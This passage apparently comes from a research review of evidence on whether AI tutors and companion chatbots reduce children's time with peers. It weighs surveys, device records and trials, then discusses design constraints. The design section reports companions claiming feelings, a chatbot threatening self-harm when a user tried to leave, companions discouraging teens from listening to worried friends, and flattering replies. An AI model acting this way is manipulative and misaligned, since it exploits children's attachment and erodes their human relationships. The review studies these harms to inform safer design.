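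These protests are strong evidence that some pupils disliked the lessons, but weak evidence about time with peers. The complaints covered broken software and poorly trained teachers as well as screen hours, nobody measured how much pupils worked together before and after, and schools where the program went smoothly didn't make the news. Still, Summit's plan included projects, which can give pupils a good reason to work together, yet the protesters mostly remembered the screens. Once every pupil has a laptop, self-directed screen work takes little effort from the teacher, while a good group project takes planning and skill. A school without enough planning time or skilled teachers may end up with only the screen work.

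### Alpha School and the free afternoon

Alpha School's 46 private schools teach core subjects through AI-supported software for two hours a day, with adults called "guides" in place of ordinary teachers. Workshops fill much of the rest of the day, and Granfield (2026) reports in *AI-powered Alpha School's afternoons are for building life skills* that they are meant to teach life skills. If two hours are enough for the core subjects, pupils could have more time together than in an ordinary school.

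Alpha's evidence concerns test scores and is mixed. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports internal data in which only 42% of pupils met Alpha's goal of learning twice as much in maths and reading. *Alpha’s Chicago School Puts AI Academics in a Two-Hour Block* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports researchers' view that the published scores don't establish what caused the results. Children whose parents can pay $55,000 a year in Chicago may well succeed at any school.

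Alpha also says its pupils' screen use is close to the national average. That addresses a complaint like the one in Brooklyn, but displacement depends on what pupils do when the screens are off. They would get much more practice at compromise from an afternoon building a robot with three classmates than from one spent on individual projects in the same room. We found no figures on how Alpha's pupils divide their afternoons between group and individual work.

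### A time budget for the school day

This table uses invented shares to illustrate how much time a tutor has to free up. Suppose a school has 240 minutes of core lessons a day, and pupils spend a quarter of that time, 60 minutes, working with each other. Breaks and lunch stay the same.

| What the school does | Minutes working with classmates | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 60 | |
| Pupils use the tutor alone for all 240 minutes | 0 | −60 |
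| Tutor alone for 120 minutes, then 120 minutes of workshops, three-quarters of them in groups | 90 | +30 |
| Tutor alone for 120 minutes, then 120 minutes of projects, a quarter of them in groups | 30 | −30 |
| Tutor for 120 minutes, half of them in pairs, then the same projects | 90 | +30 |
| Tutor replaces 30 minutes of silent exercises and nothing else | 60 | 0 |

If pupils use the tutor alone, they keep the same amount of time together only by spending as many of the freed minutes with each other as they used to spend working together. If they lose 60 minutes of shared work and gain 120 free minutes, they need to spend half of the free time together. If the same pupils need three hours with the tutor to cover the material, only 60 minutes are free, and they would have to spend all of them together. In a school where pupils used to work together for only 24 minutes a day, a fifth of a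 free two-hour afternoon would be enough. A tutor therefore threatens time with peers most in schools that already use a lot of group work, and it could add the most where pupils now sit in silence.

Having pupils work in pairs for half their tutor time gives them as much time with other children as filling the afternoon with group workshops, and a school can do it without changing its timetable. Olsen and colleagues' results suggest that pupils needn't learn less this way, as long as they practise routine steps individually.

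The budget counts every shared minute equally, which is too simple. If the results of the cooperative learning trial hold up, thirty minutes of a jigsaw lesson may teach more empathy than an hour of chatting over worksheets.

Arshad reports that 2,600 public-school pupils now use Alpha's software. A public school can buy the two-hour lessons more easily than it can hire staff to run workshops every afternoon. Whether these pupils gain or lose time with each other therefore depends on what their schools cut to make room for the software and how the schools use any time it frees.

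## Surveys, device records and long-term studies of AI companions

Experiments can't show how long children choose to talk to chatbots outside school, so surveys and phone records are the main evidence on step 1, the claim that children use AI socially in amounts that matter. Studies that also measure contact with people provide evidence on step 2, the claim that this use reduces interaction with peers.

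### Why surveys report such different figures

In spring 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It reported that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In February and March 2026, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and reported that only 8% had ever used one (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026, *Talking to machines*).

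Most of the gap comes from how the surveys defined a companion. Common Sense Media counted ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion. Herbert and colleagues gave children a list of products and classified each by how its maker marketed it, so a boy who told ChatGPT about his parents' divorce every night would count as using an assistant. By that definition, 78% of the children had used an assistant. The Australian survey also included younger children, but this explains little of the gap, since only 10% of its teenagers had used a companion app. Some children may have hidden their use because the researchers recruited them through their parents. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it.

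The Australian survey also asked what children did with the products, which matters more for displacement. Among children who had used an assistant, 28% (about 22% of all children surveyed) had used it socially, for example to chat about their interests, role-play or flirt. No more than 8% of all children had ever opened a companion app. Most social use therefore happens in general chatbots, and a survey that asks only about companion apps will miss it.

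A broad question can overstate social use just as badly. Of the Australian users, 54% had used AI for something "personal", but that category included advice about physical health, so asking whether to ice a sprained ankle would count. When Herbert and colleagues asked why children used AI, far fewer gave reasons that suggest a substitute for friends. About 5% of users wanted a friend, 5% wanted company or to feel less lonely, 6% had nobody else to talk to and 7% found it hard to talk to real people.

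Surveys that leave out non-users also produce higher figures. In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France, all of whom had used a chatbot. In the United States, 36% used one daily. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup figure of about 20% daily use for the United States, Canada and Britain, but Gallup also counted people who never use AI. If six in ten American teenagers used chatbots, 36% of those users would be about 22% of all American teenagers, close to Gallup's figure.

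Gallup's study, the largest, surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (2026). It found that 33% had used AI for companionship. Because five of the eight ages in that range are adult, the figure is only a rough guide to 15-year-olds and can't be applied to ten-year-olds. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar result, more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, from a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation.

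| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Any AI used as a companion, including ChatGPT | 72% ever |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australians aged 10 to 17 | Apps marketed as companions | 8% ever |
| Herbert and colleagues | The same children | Social use of an assistant such as ChatGPT | About 22% ever |
| Bickham and colleagues | Chatbot users aged 13 to 17 | Socialising with a chatbot often or almost always | 30% in the US, 34% in Brazil, 13% in France |
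| Gallup | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Use of AI as a companion | 33% |

Excluding the first two rows, which use the broadest and the narrowest definitions, the estimates mostly fall between a fifth and a third. Common Sense Media's narrower figure also fits, since 33% of the teenagers it surveyed used AI companions for social interaction or relationships. So a substantial minority of teenagers have used AI socially. But most of these figures count anyone who has ever done so, including someone who role-played with a chatbot only twice and lost almost no time with friends.

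Gallup ran its study with the Digital Wellness Lab, which also produced the three-country survey. The study's web page, Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital*, has a title that continues "Pinterest Report Launch", which suggests that Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, was involved. The Lab had also created a pledge for technology companies with Pinterest, according to Pinterest's *The Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023). Neither fact shows who paid for the Gallup study. If Pinterest did, it would be interested mainly in the results on social media, such as the finding that young people who scroll through posts when lonely find it about as helpful as others find seeing a friend. The figures on AI companions matter less to its business.

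### Minutes recorded on children's devices

People are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, so *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used device records instead. The records came from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices, and covered 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Anne Maheux, the lead researcher, warned that chatbots may teach young people to expect agreement.

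About a third of the children (31.9%) had used a generative AI app. The share was 9% at ages 8–9, 20% at ages 10–12 and 50% at ages 15–17. Seven of the 17 most common apps were companion apps, led by PolyBuzz with 172 users and Character.AI with 128. The user counts for the seven add up to 423, and some children probably used more than one, so at most 6.5% of the children used any of them. This is close to the 8% in the Australian survey, which makes it less likely that many Australian children hid their use.

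Users spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day in AI apps, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds. A few children who used the apps heavily raised the average, including one who used them for nearly three hours a day.

A small group of children accounted for most of the use. A quarter of users spent at most 0.04 minutes a day, the next quarter at most 0.18 and the third quarter at most 0.84. Even if everyone in those three groups had spent their group's maximum, they would account for only about 11% of all the minutes. The heaviest quarter of users, about 8% of all the children, therefore accounted for at least 88% and averaged at least 8.4 minutes a day.

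This table shows the most time with friends that each kind of child could have lost, assuming every minute with AI would otherwise have been spent with a friend.

| | Minutes with AI a day | Most time lost with friends a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 6,488 children | 0.76 | 5 minutes |
| Median user | 0.18 | 1 minute |
| Average user | 2.37 | 17 minutes |
| Average for the heaviest quarter of users | At least 8.4 | About an hour |
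| User three standard deviations above the average | 34 | 4 hours |
| Heaviest user | 172.5 | 20 hours |

Five minutes a week with AI could not matter much to most children's social development, but four hours a week could, particularly for a child with few friends. A study of the average child could therefore find no effect even if a small group lost a great deal. In a study of 1,000 children like these, only about 80 would belong to the heaviest quarter of users, and far fewer would spend half an hour a day with AI. To learn about the children most at risk, researchers have to recruit heavy users deliberately.

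These figures are probably too low. The app mostly measured time spent typing, and it missed chatbots that children opened in a web browser or spoke to aloud. Families who pay for a monitoring app may also restrict AI more than others do, and use has probably grown since April 2025. Even if the true figures were ten times as high, the median user would spend less than two minutes a day with AI, but the average would be about 24 minutes and the heaviest quarter would average well over an hour.

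Five of the eight researchers worked for Aura, which sells its app to worried parents. That would give them a reason to emphasise heavy use. The paper's abstract says that the heaviest users spend over 40 minutes a day, but that figure fits weekends, and the figure for all days is about 34 minutes. However, the paper also reports a median of 11 seconds, which a company trying to frighten parents would be unlikely to publish.

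The device records give little evidence of what AI use replaced. Children who spent more time on social apps also spent slightly more time on AI (a correlation of 0.20), so AI does not seem to be drawing children away from messaging each other, though children who are on their phones a lot probably use all kinds of apps more. Children spent only 1.5 minutes on AI for every 100 minutes on social apps. If apps are displacing time that American children would spend together in person, AI is so far unlikely to be a main cause.

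### Time with friends before chatbots

American teenagers were already spending less time together in person before chatbots could hold a conversation. Twenge, Spitzberg and Campbell (2019), in *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents in the 21st century*, found that college-bound high-school seniors in 2016 spent about an hour less a day on in-person social activities than seniors in the late 1980s. The US Surgeon General's advisory *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation* (2023) reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent roughly 150 minutes a day in person with friends in 2003 and 40 in 2020. Pandemic lockdowns account for part of the second decline, but the first predates them.

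ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots did not cause either decline. If teenagers see even less of each other in 2027 than in 2022, researchers will have to work out how much of the change continues this trend. Heavy use is also more serious when young people already spend little time with friends. Using a chatbot for 34 minutes a day could have replaced at most about a quarter of a typical young person's time with friends in 2003, but most of it in 2020.

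The decline in children's time together may also have made AI companions more attractive. A girl whose friends rarely meet after school has more empty evenings than her mother had at her age, and she may fill some of them with a chatbot. In that case, AI use would be correlated with low contact without having caused it.

### How teenagers compare AI with friends

Most teenagers who use AI companions prefer people. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67% of users found conversations with AI less satisfying than conversations with friends, and 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, while 6% spent more time with the AI. However, 31% found conversations with AI at least as satisfying, and 33% had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI instead of a person.

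That last figure, about a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed, is the best survey evidence of functional displacement, but it does not show whom the AI replaced. A boy who asks a chatbot about a rash instead of asking his father has not replaced a friend. The figure also counts a teenager who turned to an AI instead of a person once the same as one who does it every night.

Bickham and colleagues found signs that many teenagers consult AI as well as other people. More than half of the teenagers in each country had also sought advice from parents or peers on the topics they took to a chatbot. In the United States, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. Boys were also more likely to role-play with them frequently (40% compared with 23%). If companions displace friendships, American boys may be affected more. But Herbert and colleagues found no difference between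 boys and girls in Australia, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

In the Young Life survey, most of those who had an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, Crossmap News reports. The word "some" makes this easy to agree with, since almost everyone has a relative they would not confide in. One possible reason for the ease is that chatbots seem not to judge. Three-quarters of the American and French teenagers in Bickham and colleagues' study called a chatbot they often used "nonjudgmental", a quality close to the agreeableness that worries Maheux and Clark.

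Younger children may use AI for company more than teenagers do. Among Australian users aged 10 to 12, 21% had used AI to "hang out" or chat about things they liked, compared with 15% of teenagers. Teenagers more often asked for advice about a situation, their health or their wellbeing. The higher figure for younger children fits Sullivan's idea that children of about this age are looking for a close friend, but a ten-year-old who just enjoys asking a chatbot about dinosaurs might give the same answer.

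### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Young people who use AI as a companion are lonelier on average. Gallup found this across the 16 countries it surveyed, and Herbener and Damholdt (2025) reported a similar link among Danish high-school students. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among teenagers who were gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of heterosexual teenagers, though the first group included only 96 people.

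A link like this would appear even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness. In a group of 100 teenagers, 20 of them lonely, half of the lonely ones might try an AI companion, along with a quarter of the other 80. Ten of the 30 users would then be lonely, or one in three, compared with 10 of the 70 non-users, or one in seven. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect, loneliness, is really the cause. The compensation theory predicts this pattern of use.

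Gallup's figures also show that young people can have both AI companions and friends. Gault reports that 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI companions, 26% of the sample, or nearly four in five companion users, would still have both an AI companion and a strong friendship. So most companion users have not lost all their friends, although they may see less of them than before.

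A third factor may also cause both a lack of strong friendships and chatbot use. In Gallup's survey, young people with no strong friendships of any kind stood out most for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. The link remained after Gallup adjusted for country, gender, age, type of area and how well the young person got on with their parents. A teenager with no trusted teacher, coach or aunt may have trouble making friends and may also turn to a chatbot for advice, without either one causing the other. Gallup's researchers say their survey can't settle the question because they asked each person only once.

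### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* followed users of Character.AI over time and measured their contact with people, so it comes closer to testing step 2 than any of the surveys. But all of the participants were adults, aged 18 to 90 at the start, with a median age of 27. They lived in the United States, had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. The researchers recruited them on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies.

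The first survey had 1,182 participants, and 439 of them answered a second one about a year later. Each time, the researchers asked six questions about well-being, such as whether participants felt lonely or had people who supported them. They also measured how intensely participants used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero.

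People who used the chatbots more intensely at first also tended to use them more intensely a year later (β = 0.43). By then they used them more for companionship (β = 0.32) and confided in them more (β = 0.28), even after allowing for how much they had done so at the start. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Chatbot use that starts as entertainment can therefore become something closer to friendship, which is a reason not to judge a child's use by why she first downloaded the app.

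People who used chatbots more intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being, but their figures don't support the word "mainly".

The researchers used mediation analysis to divide the link between use and well-being into a part that runs through in-person contact and a part that does not. The first part is the link between use and contact multiplied by the link between contact and well-being, or −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02. The remaining part was −0.06, so in-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total. They emphasise that the remaining part was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074). But narrowly missing significance does not show that it is zero,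 and the estimate was more than twice as large as the part through in-person contact, which they said was the main one.

Mediation analysis also assumes that the causes run in the stated order. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. A man who had just moved to a city where he knew nobody might report heavy use, little contact and low well-being, and the analysis would attribute the effects of the move to the chatbot. If the researchers had also asked about contact in the first survey, they could have checked whether it fell before or after heavy chatbot use.

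One of their own checks suggests that this matters. They estimated each person's use at different points during the year by combining the figures from the two surveys. The link with well-being was strongest when the estimate relied on use at the time of the second survey, and weakened the more it relied on use a year earlier. Use in the first survey had no significant direct link with later well-being. This would make sense if only recent use does harm, but also if people who feel bad now are using chatbots more now.

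The question about contact was also crude. Participants estimated how much time per day they had spent with other people in person over the past week, from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. This included time with colleagues and relatives as well as friends, and someone who saw people for four hours a day got the same score as someone who saw them for ten. For most schoolchildren, nearly every school day would fall into the top category. A study of children would need to ask about the hours after school, or about particular friends.

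### Who drops out

The Character.AI panel lost 63% of its participants between the two surveys, mostly because 60% of the original group no longer used Prolific. This loss could bias the results if the people who left differed from those who stayed. If people left at random, the results would be less precise but not biased.

Here they did differ, with the people who returned being lighter users and less happy. Each standard deviation of more intense chatbot use at the start was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning, and each standard deviation of higher well-being with about 27% lower odds. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this doesn't mean that Character.AI made people less satisfied, because the first average includes many satisfied people who never came back.

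The bias could also distort the measured link between use and well-being. If heavy users who were doing well got busy and left Prolific while those doing badly stayed, heavy use would look more harmful than it is. If the most troubled heavy users left instead, it would look less harmful than it is.

The researchers adjusted for drop-out with a Heckman correction. They estimated how likely each person was to return, based on their first answers and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. They then used this estimate to adjust the results. The method works well only if the researchers have modelled the reasons for leaving correctly. It can't do much about someone who, for example, became severely depressed in month six and stopped answering surveys.

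A long-term study of children could avoid some of this by recruiting through schools, where pupils are still enrolled a year later. Banerjee and colleagues did this when they followed primary-school pupils for two years. But a chatbot study in schools would need thousands of pupils because, for the reason the Aura records show, few of them would be heavy users.

### Trials and panels with adults

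Randomised trials can rule out reverse causation. The best-known one lasted four weeks and is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI. The trial assigned 981 adults to versions of ChatGPT that communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

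Voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer each day, whichever version they had, were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end of the study.

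The last result doesn't establish displacement, because the researchers assigned each participant a chatbot but participants decided how long to use it. Someone whose friends were away that month might have talked to it for longer, so the result has the same weakness as a survey. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

In *A longitudinal randomized control study of companion chatbot use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a comparison without AI, playing word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to participants' social lives. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a smaller effect is possible. Ten minutes a day is more than most children in the Aura records spent with AI, but much less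 than the heaviest users did.

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a person among students at the University of British Columbia in Canada. Antipov reports that talking to a fellow student reduced loneliness by about 9%, and talking to a chatbot by about 2%. The fellow student was a stranger, so the result doesn't depend on an existing friendship. It suggests that a lonely student who spends the evening with a chatbot may lose some of the comfort that even a new acquaintance would have given. But the researchers arranged these conversations, and a lonely teenager may have no such partner.

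In *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed a panel of adults for twelve months and tested the link in both directions. *Living with AI Companions* cites their study among those that associate companion use with greater loneliness, and also cites studies that found AI companions reduce it. Both findings can be right, because a conversation may make someone feel better for an hour while a year of such conversations may leave them with fewer people to call. A trial that measures loneliness straight after a chat can detect only the first effect.

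Studies of adults could overstate or understate the effects of AI companions on children. The effects could be smaller in children because school gives them daily company that an adult who works from home may lack. But a 27-year-old who talks mostly to a chatbot for a year will still know how to make up after a quarrel, while a ten-year-old who does the same may miss the time when she would have learned it.

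### A panel of adolescents

In *AI Technology Panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) twice surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of about 13, about their mental health problems and dependence on AI. The share they classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more mental health problems in the first survey were more dependent on AI in the second, after accounting for their initial dependence. Dependence in the first survey did not predict more mental health problems in the second.

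This is better evidence that troubled teenagers turn to AI than that AI makes them troubled. Motives explained part of the link, since adolescents with more problems more often used AI to escape or for social contact. But the researchers studied AI in general, so a pupil who couldn't do homework without a chatbot could count as dependent even if she never talked to it about her life. They also measured mental health, and a teenager can feel fine while seeing less of her friends. The study is good evidence that reverse causation is a problem in studies of minors, but it does not test whether AI companions reduce the time they spend with each other.

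## Design constraints the evidence supports

A design constraint is a rule about what a product must or must not do, such as never messaging a child who has closed the app. Researchers, doctors and campaign groups have proposed many for AI that children use. A constraint helps against displacement only if it breaks one of the four steps. It can keep children's social use of AI small (step 1), stop that use from replacing interaction with peers (step 2), or get the AI to teach more of what peers teach (step 4). No product can change whether children learn from each other (step 3), but if they do, designers have a reason to bring children together.

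A constraint is "tested" here if researchers varied it and measured how children responded, "inferred" if the evidence comes from adults, other technology or a related question, and "proposed" if experts recommend it without such evidence. None of the experiments measured whether children then spent more time with friends, so even the tested constraints have not been shown to reduce displacement.

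The constraints also have to cover general chatbots. Linthicum, Hancock and colleagues (2026) call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions*, a Stanford report that grew out of a workshop co-organised with the AI company Anthropic. The Australian survey supports this, since far more children had used an assistant socially than had ever opened a companion app. But a company can apply a children's rule only if it knows which users are children. The Stanford group prefers age checks on the device to checks in every app, but acknowledges that no trusted third-party system for this exists yet. A company can avoid the problem with constraints that adults would also accept, such as not making users feel guilty for leaving, because it can apply them to everyone.

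### A review of 100 studies

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18 and matched each safeguard to the risks it addresses. They counted 52 safeguards and 80 safeguard-risk pairs. Researchers had only proposed the safeguard in 40 of the pairs, had designed or built it in 26, and had evaluated it in 14 (18%).

According to the abstract, most risks have only proposed safeguards, but the detailed count puts 11 of the 36 risks in that group. Another 5 had no safeguard at all, and 10 had at least one evaluated safeguard. The evaluations often measured a program's accuracy, not whether children came to less harm. No study tested a safeguard after children had had time to find a way around it. For AI companions, no trial of stopping points or of prompts to reconnect with people lasted long enough to show whether users became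 less attached.

The review searched eight conference series and took 71 of its papers from one of them, so it misses some relevant experiments. For example, the robot study by van Straten and colleagues appeared in a journal outside the search.

### What a chatbot says about itself

Testers for Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* found that companions often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. Many young children might believe them. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a framework for doctors by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker published in May 2026, cites a study of children aged six to ten in which 65% thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought it could be trusted with a secret. A child who thinks so may tell the assistant what she would otherwise have told a classmate. A rule that AI must not claim friendship or feelings is therefore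 aimed at functional displacement (step 2).

Radesky and colleagues would let a chatbot build rapport only to serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring, and not to create attachment for its own sake. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) similarly treats humanlike behaviour as something designers can adjust to reduce risk. The best evidence for adjusting it is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which young people felt closer to a chatbot that promised to care about them than to a kind but plainer one.

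It is less clear whether a chatbot should also keep reminding children that it is a machine, as laws in New York and California require. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or spread what they say around school. The researchers add that reminding a lonely person that their only source of support isn't human could make things worse. Their article is an opinion paper, and they call for research on when reminders help.

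An experiment on persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports part of their argument. People discussed policy questions with a chatbot, with or without a label identifying it as AI. Afterwards, 98% of those who saw no label knew they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. But telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. A disclosure may therefore work better when it tells users something they don't know. For a 14-year-old, "this app makes more money the longer you stay" might do more than "I am an AI".

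Younger children may learn more from a simple reminder, since many of them think a device can be a friend, but results with robots are mixed. Children whom adults told about a robot's limits felt just as close to it. In a later experiment with 276 children aged eight to ten, those who heard the robot itself explain that it was a machine without human capacities felt less close to it and trusted it less than children who did not. But according to the University of Amsterdam (2021), Caroline van Straten concluded from her research that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about them. The evidence therefore supports leaving out the affectionate promises more strongly than it supports repeated reminders.

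Requiring an AI companion to be honest can also spoil pretend play. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores replies to young children from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). A reply that thanks a child for a hamburger and calls it delicious gets 1, because it misleads the child about whether the companion is alive. One that thanks her but explains that the companion runs on electricity gets 3. But a child who hands over an imaginary hamburger usually knows it is imaginary, and the Cambridge researchers criticised the toy Gabbo for refusing a pretend present. A better rule would let the toy pretend to eat the hamburger when the child has started a game, and require a truthful answer when she sincerely asks whether it gets hungry. A program will sometimes confuse the two, so it could ask whether they are pretending when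 it is unsure.

The main cost is comfort, and a company that drops such promises may lose users to one that keeps them.

### Limits, messages and endings

Radesky and colleagues name notifications and leaderboards among the features that keep children using an app for longer than they meant to. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. Replika users describe guilt about "abandoning" a companion, and some companions have said that the idea of being abandoned hurt them. Saha and colleagues cite a teenager who deleted Character.AI and still felt she had abandoned her characters, and a chatbot that threatened to harm itself when a user tried to leave.

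The most useful experiment on stopping tested a video player. Alexis Hiniker's team at the University of Washington designed the player, Coco's Videos, to let young children decide for themselves when to stop, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Apps for children should emphasize parent and child choice, researchers say* (2018). Meevee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, a company blog post that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that children planned a playlist and then used one of several versions of the player. When more videos started automatically after the playlist, children were less likely to stop by themselves, watched for longer, and needed their parents to step in more often. Locking the player at the end worked no better than simply stopping.

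Adults respond to autoplay similarly. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), 76 American Netflix users watched less per day and per session with autoplay turned off. In *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*, Hiniker recommends natural stopping points and help moving on to the next activity.

A chatbot that ends every reply with another question works somewhat like autoplay. A designer could have it stop once it has answered the question or finished the story, and wait for the child to speak. This is an inference from evidence about video, and a child may find it harder to leave a character that talks to her than a cartoon. The same reasoning supports a ban on emails and notifications that call children back. Children would lose very little, because a child who wants to talk can still open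 the app.

The case for a fixed time limit is weaker. A limit of an hour a day would affect very few of the children in the Aura phone records. Those few are the ones step 1 is most concerned with, but a limit on one app can send them to another, and Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may do this. With an hour on each app, a girl with accounts on seven companion apps could still spend seven hours a day on them. A timer might also cut off a girl who has just begun to describe being bullied, so a limit should at least let the conversation reach a proper end.

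Ending a long relationship with an AI companion gently is harder. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, upset children by dying, but others grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy departure like this might make parting from a companion less distressing. They present their causal claims as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

### Room for a second child

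A product that a second child can join makes step 2 less likely. Hiniker recommends apps that several players can reach from all sides and that let a child pause to talk to someone. The direct evidence comes from experiments in which robots acting as go-betweens made pairs and small groups of children more cooperative, though only in short sessions.

Classroom studies reviewed by Saha and colleagues suggest that a device for two children should speak rarely and address its prompts to both of them. In these studies, rapid prompts from the AI interrupted children's discussions, and one child often did most of the work. Some children fell silent when classmates used the AI's answers to dismiss their ideas, and others took their questions to the AI instead of their classmates. These accounts are among the more direct evidence of functional displacement in schools, although the review doesn't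 establish how common such behaviour is.

A device that follows several speakers also needs better speech recognition than Gabbo had, and it records children whose parents never agreed to the recording. When children only need to make simple choices, giving each child a coloured button avoids both problems.

Keeping the device in a shared room relies on the same idea. The Cambridge researchers recommend this for toys, but nobody has compared families who follow the advice with families who don't. Designers can make the advice easier to follow by using a loudspeaker instead of headphones or by giving a toy a charging base that stays in the living room. A four-year-old loses little by this. A 15-year-old who wants to ask about her sexuality may have good reason not to ask in front of her brothers, and teenagers in Saha and colleagues' review said constant monitoring damages their trust in their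 parents. The constraint therefore makes more sense for toys than for teenagers' chatbots.

### Feelings, quarrels and deserved disagreement

When a boy tells a chatbot that his best friend has stopped speaking to him, it can keep him talking to it or help him talk to the friend. Common Sense Media's testers found that companions could do worse, discouraging them from listening when they mentioned that their real friends were worried about how much they used the companion. Linthicum and colleagues argue that companions should be practice grounds for human connection, not replacements for it. This addresses functional displacement, but a chatbot's advice to talk to someone is still only a proposed way to increase contact between children.

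"Talk to a trusted adult" can also sound like a dismissal. The advice works better if the chatbot first listens, then asks who the boy could talk to and helps him plan what to say. If his father is the problem, a chatbot that automatically alerts his parents could put him in danger. Saha and colleagues describe consent gates, where the system asks the child before sharing information with anyone else, but note that designers still need a procedure for serious danger when the child refuses.

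The evidence for designing chatbots to disagree is stronger, though it comes only from adults. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies made participants 28% less willing to repair a quarrel when they considered a hypothetical conversation, and 10% less willing when they chatted live about a conflict of their own. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A chatbot could therefore ask a child "What do you think Leo thought was happening?" before taking a side. Nobody has yet tested whether this question makes adults or children more willing to make up.

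In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin objects that whether a chatbot does harm depends on what people would have done without it. A child who would otherwise have brooded alone might be better off even with a flattering chatbot. Knox and colleagues answer this by defining harm relative to both having no companion and having a better-designed one. Cheng and colleagues tested only the second comparison, which is the one a designer needs when choosing between flattery and candour, but it leaves open whether a child should use a chatbot at all.

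The objection that this is paternalistic, because the designer decides that a child needs to hear the other side, is weaker for an eight-year-old than for a 17-year-old. Children already live with teachers and parents who tell them when they are being unfair, and the argument over paternalism in the Stanford workshop concerned adults. A more serious problem is that a chatbot may be wrong about the quarrel because it has heard only one side, so asking about the other child is safer than ruling on who was right.

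Designers should also let a companion disagree with a child when there is reason to, but not have it stage conflict. It can tell her that seven times eight isn't 54, or that her friend may have had a reason for what he did, without pretending. A companion that sulks when a child is rude, so that she can practise apologising, would break the rule on honesty, and nobody has tested whether the lesson carries over to friends.

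### Group time around AI tutors

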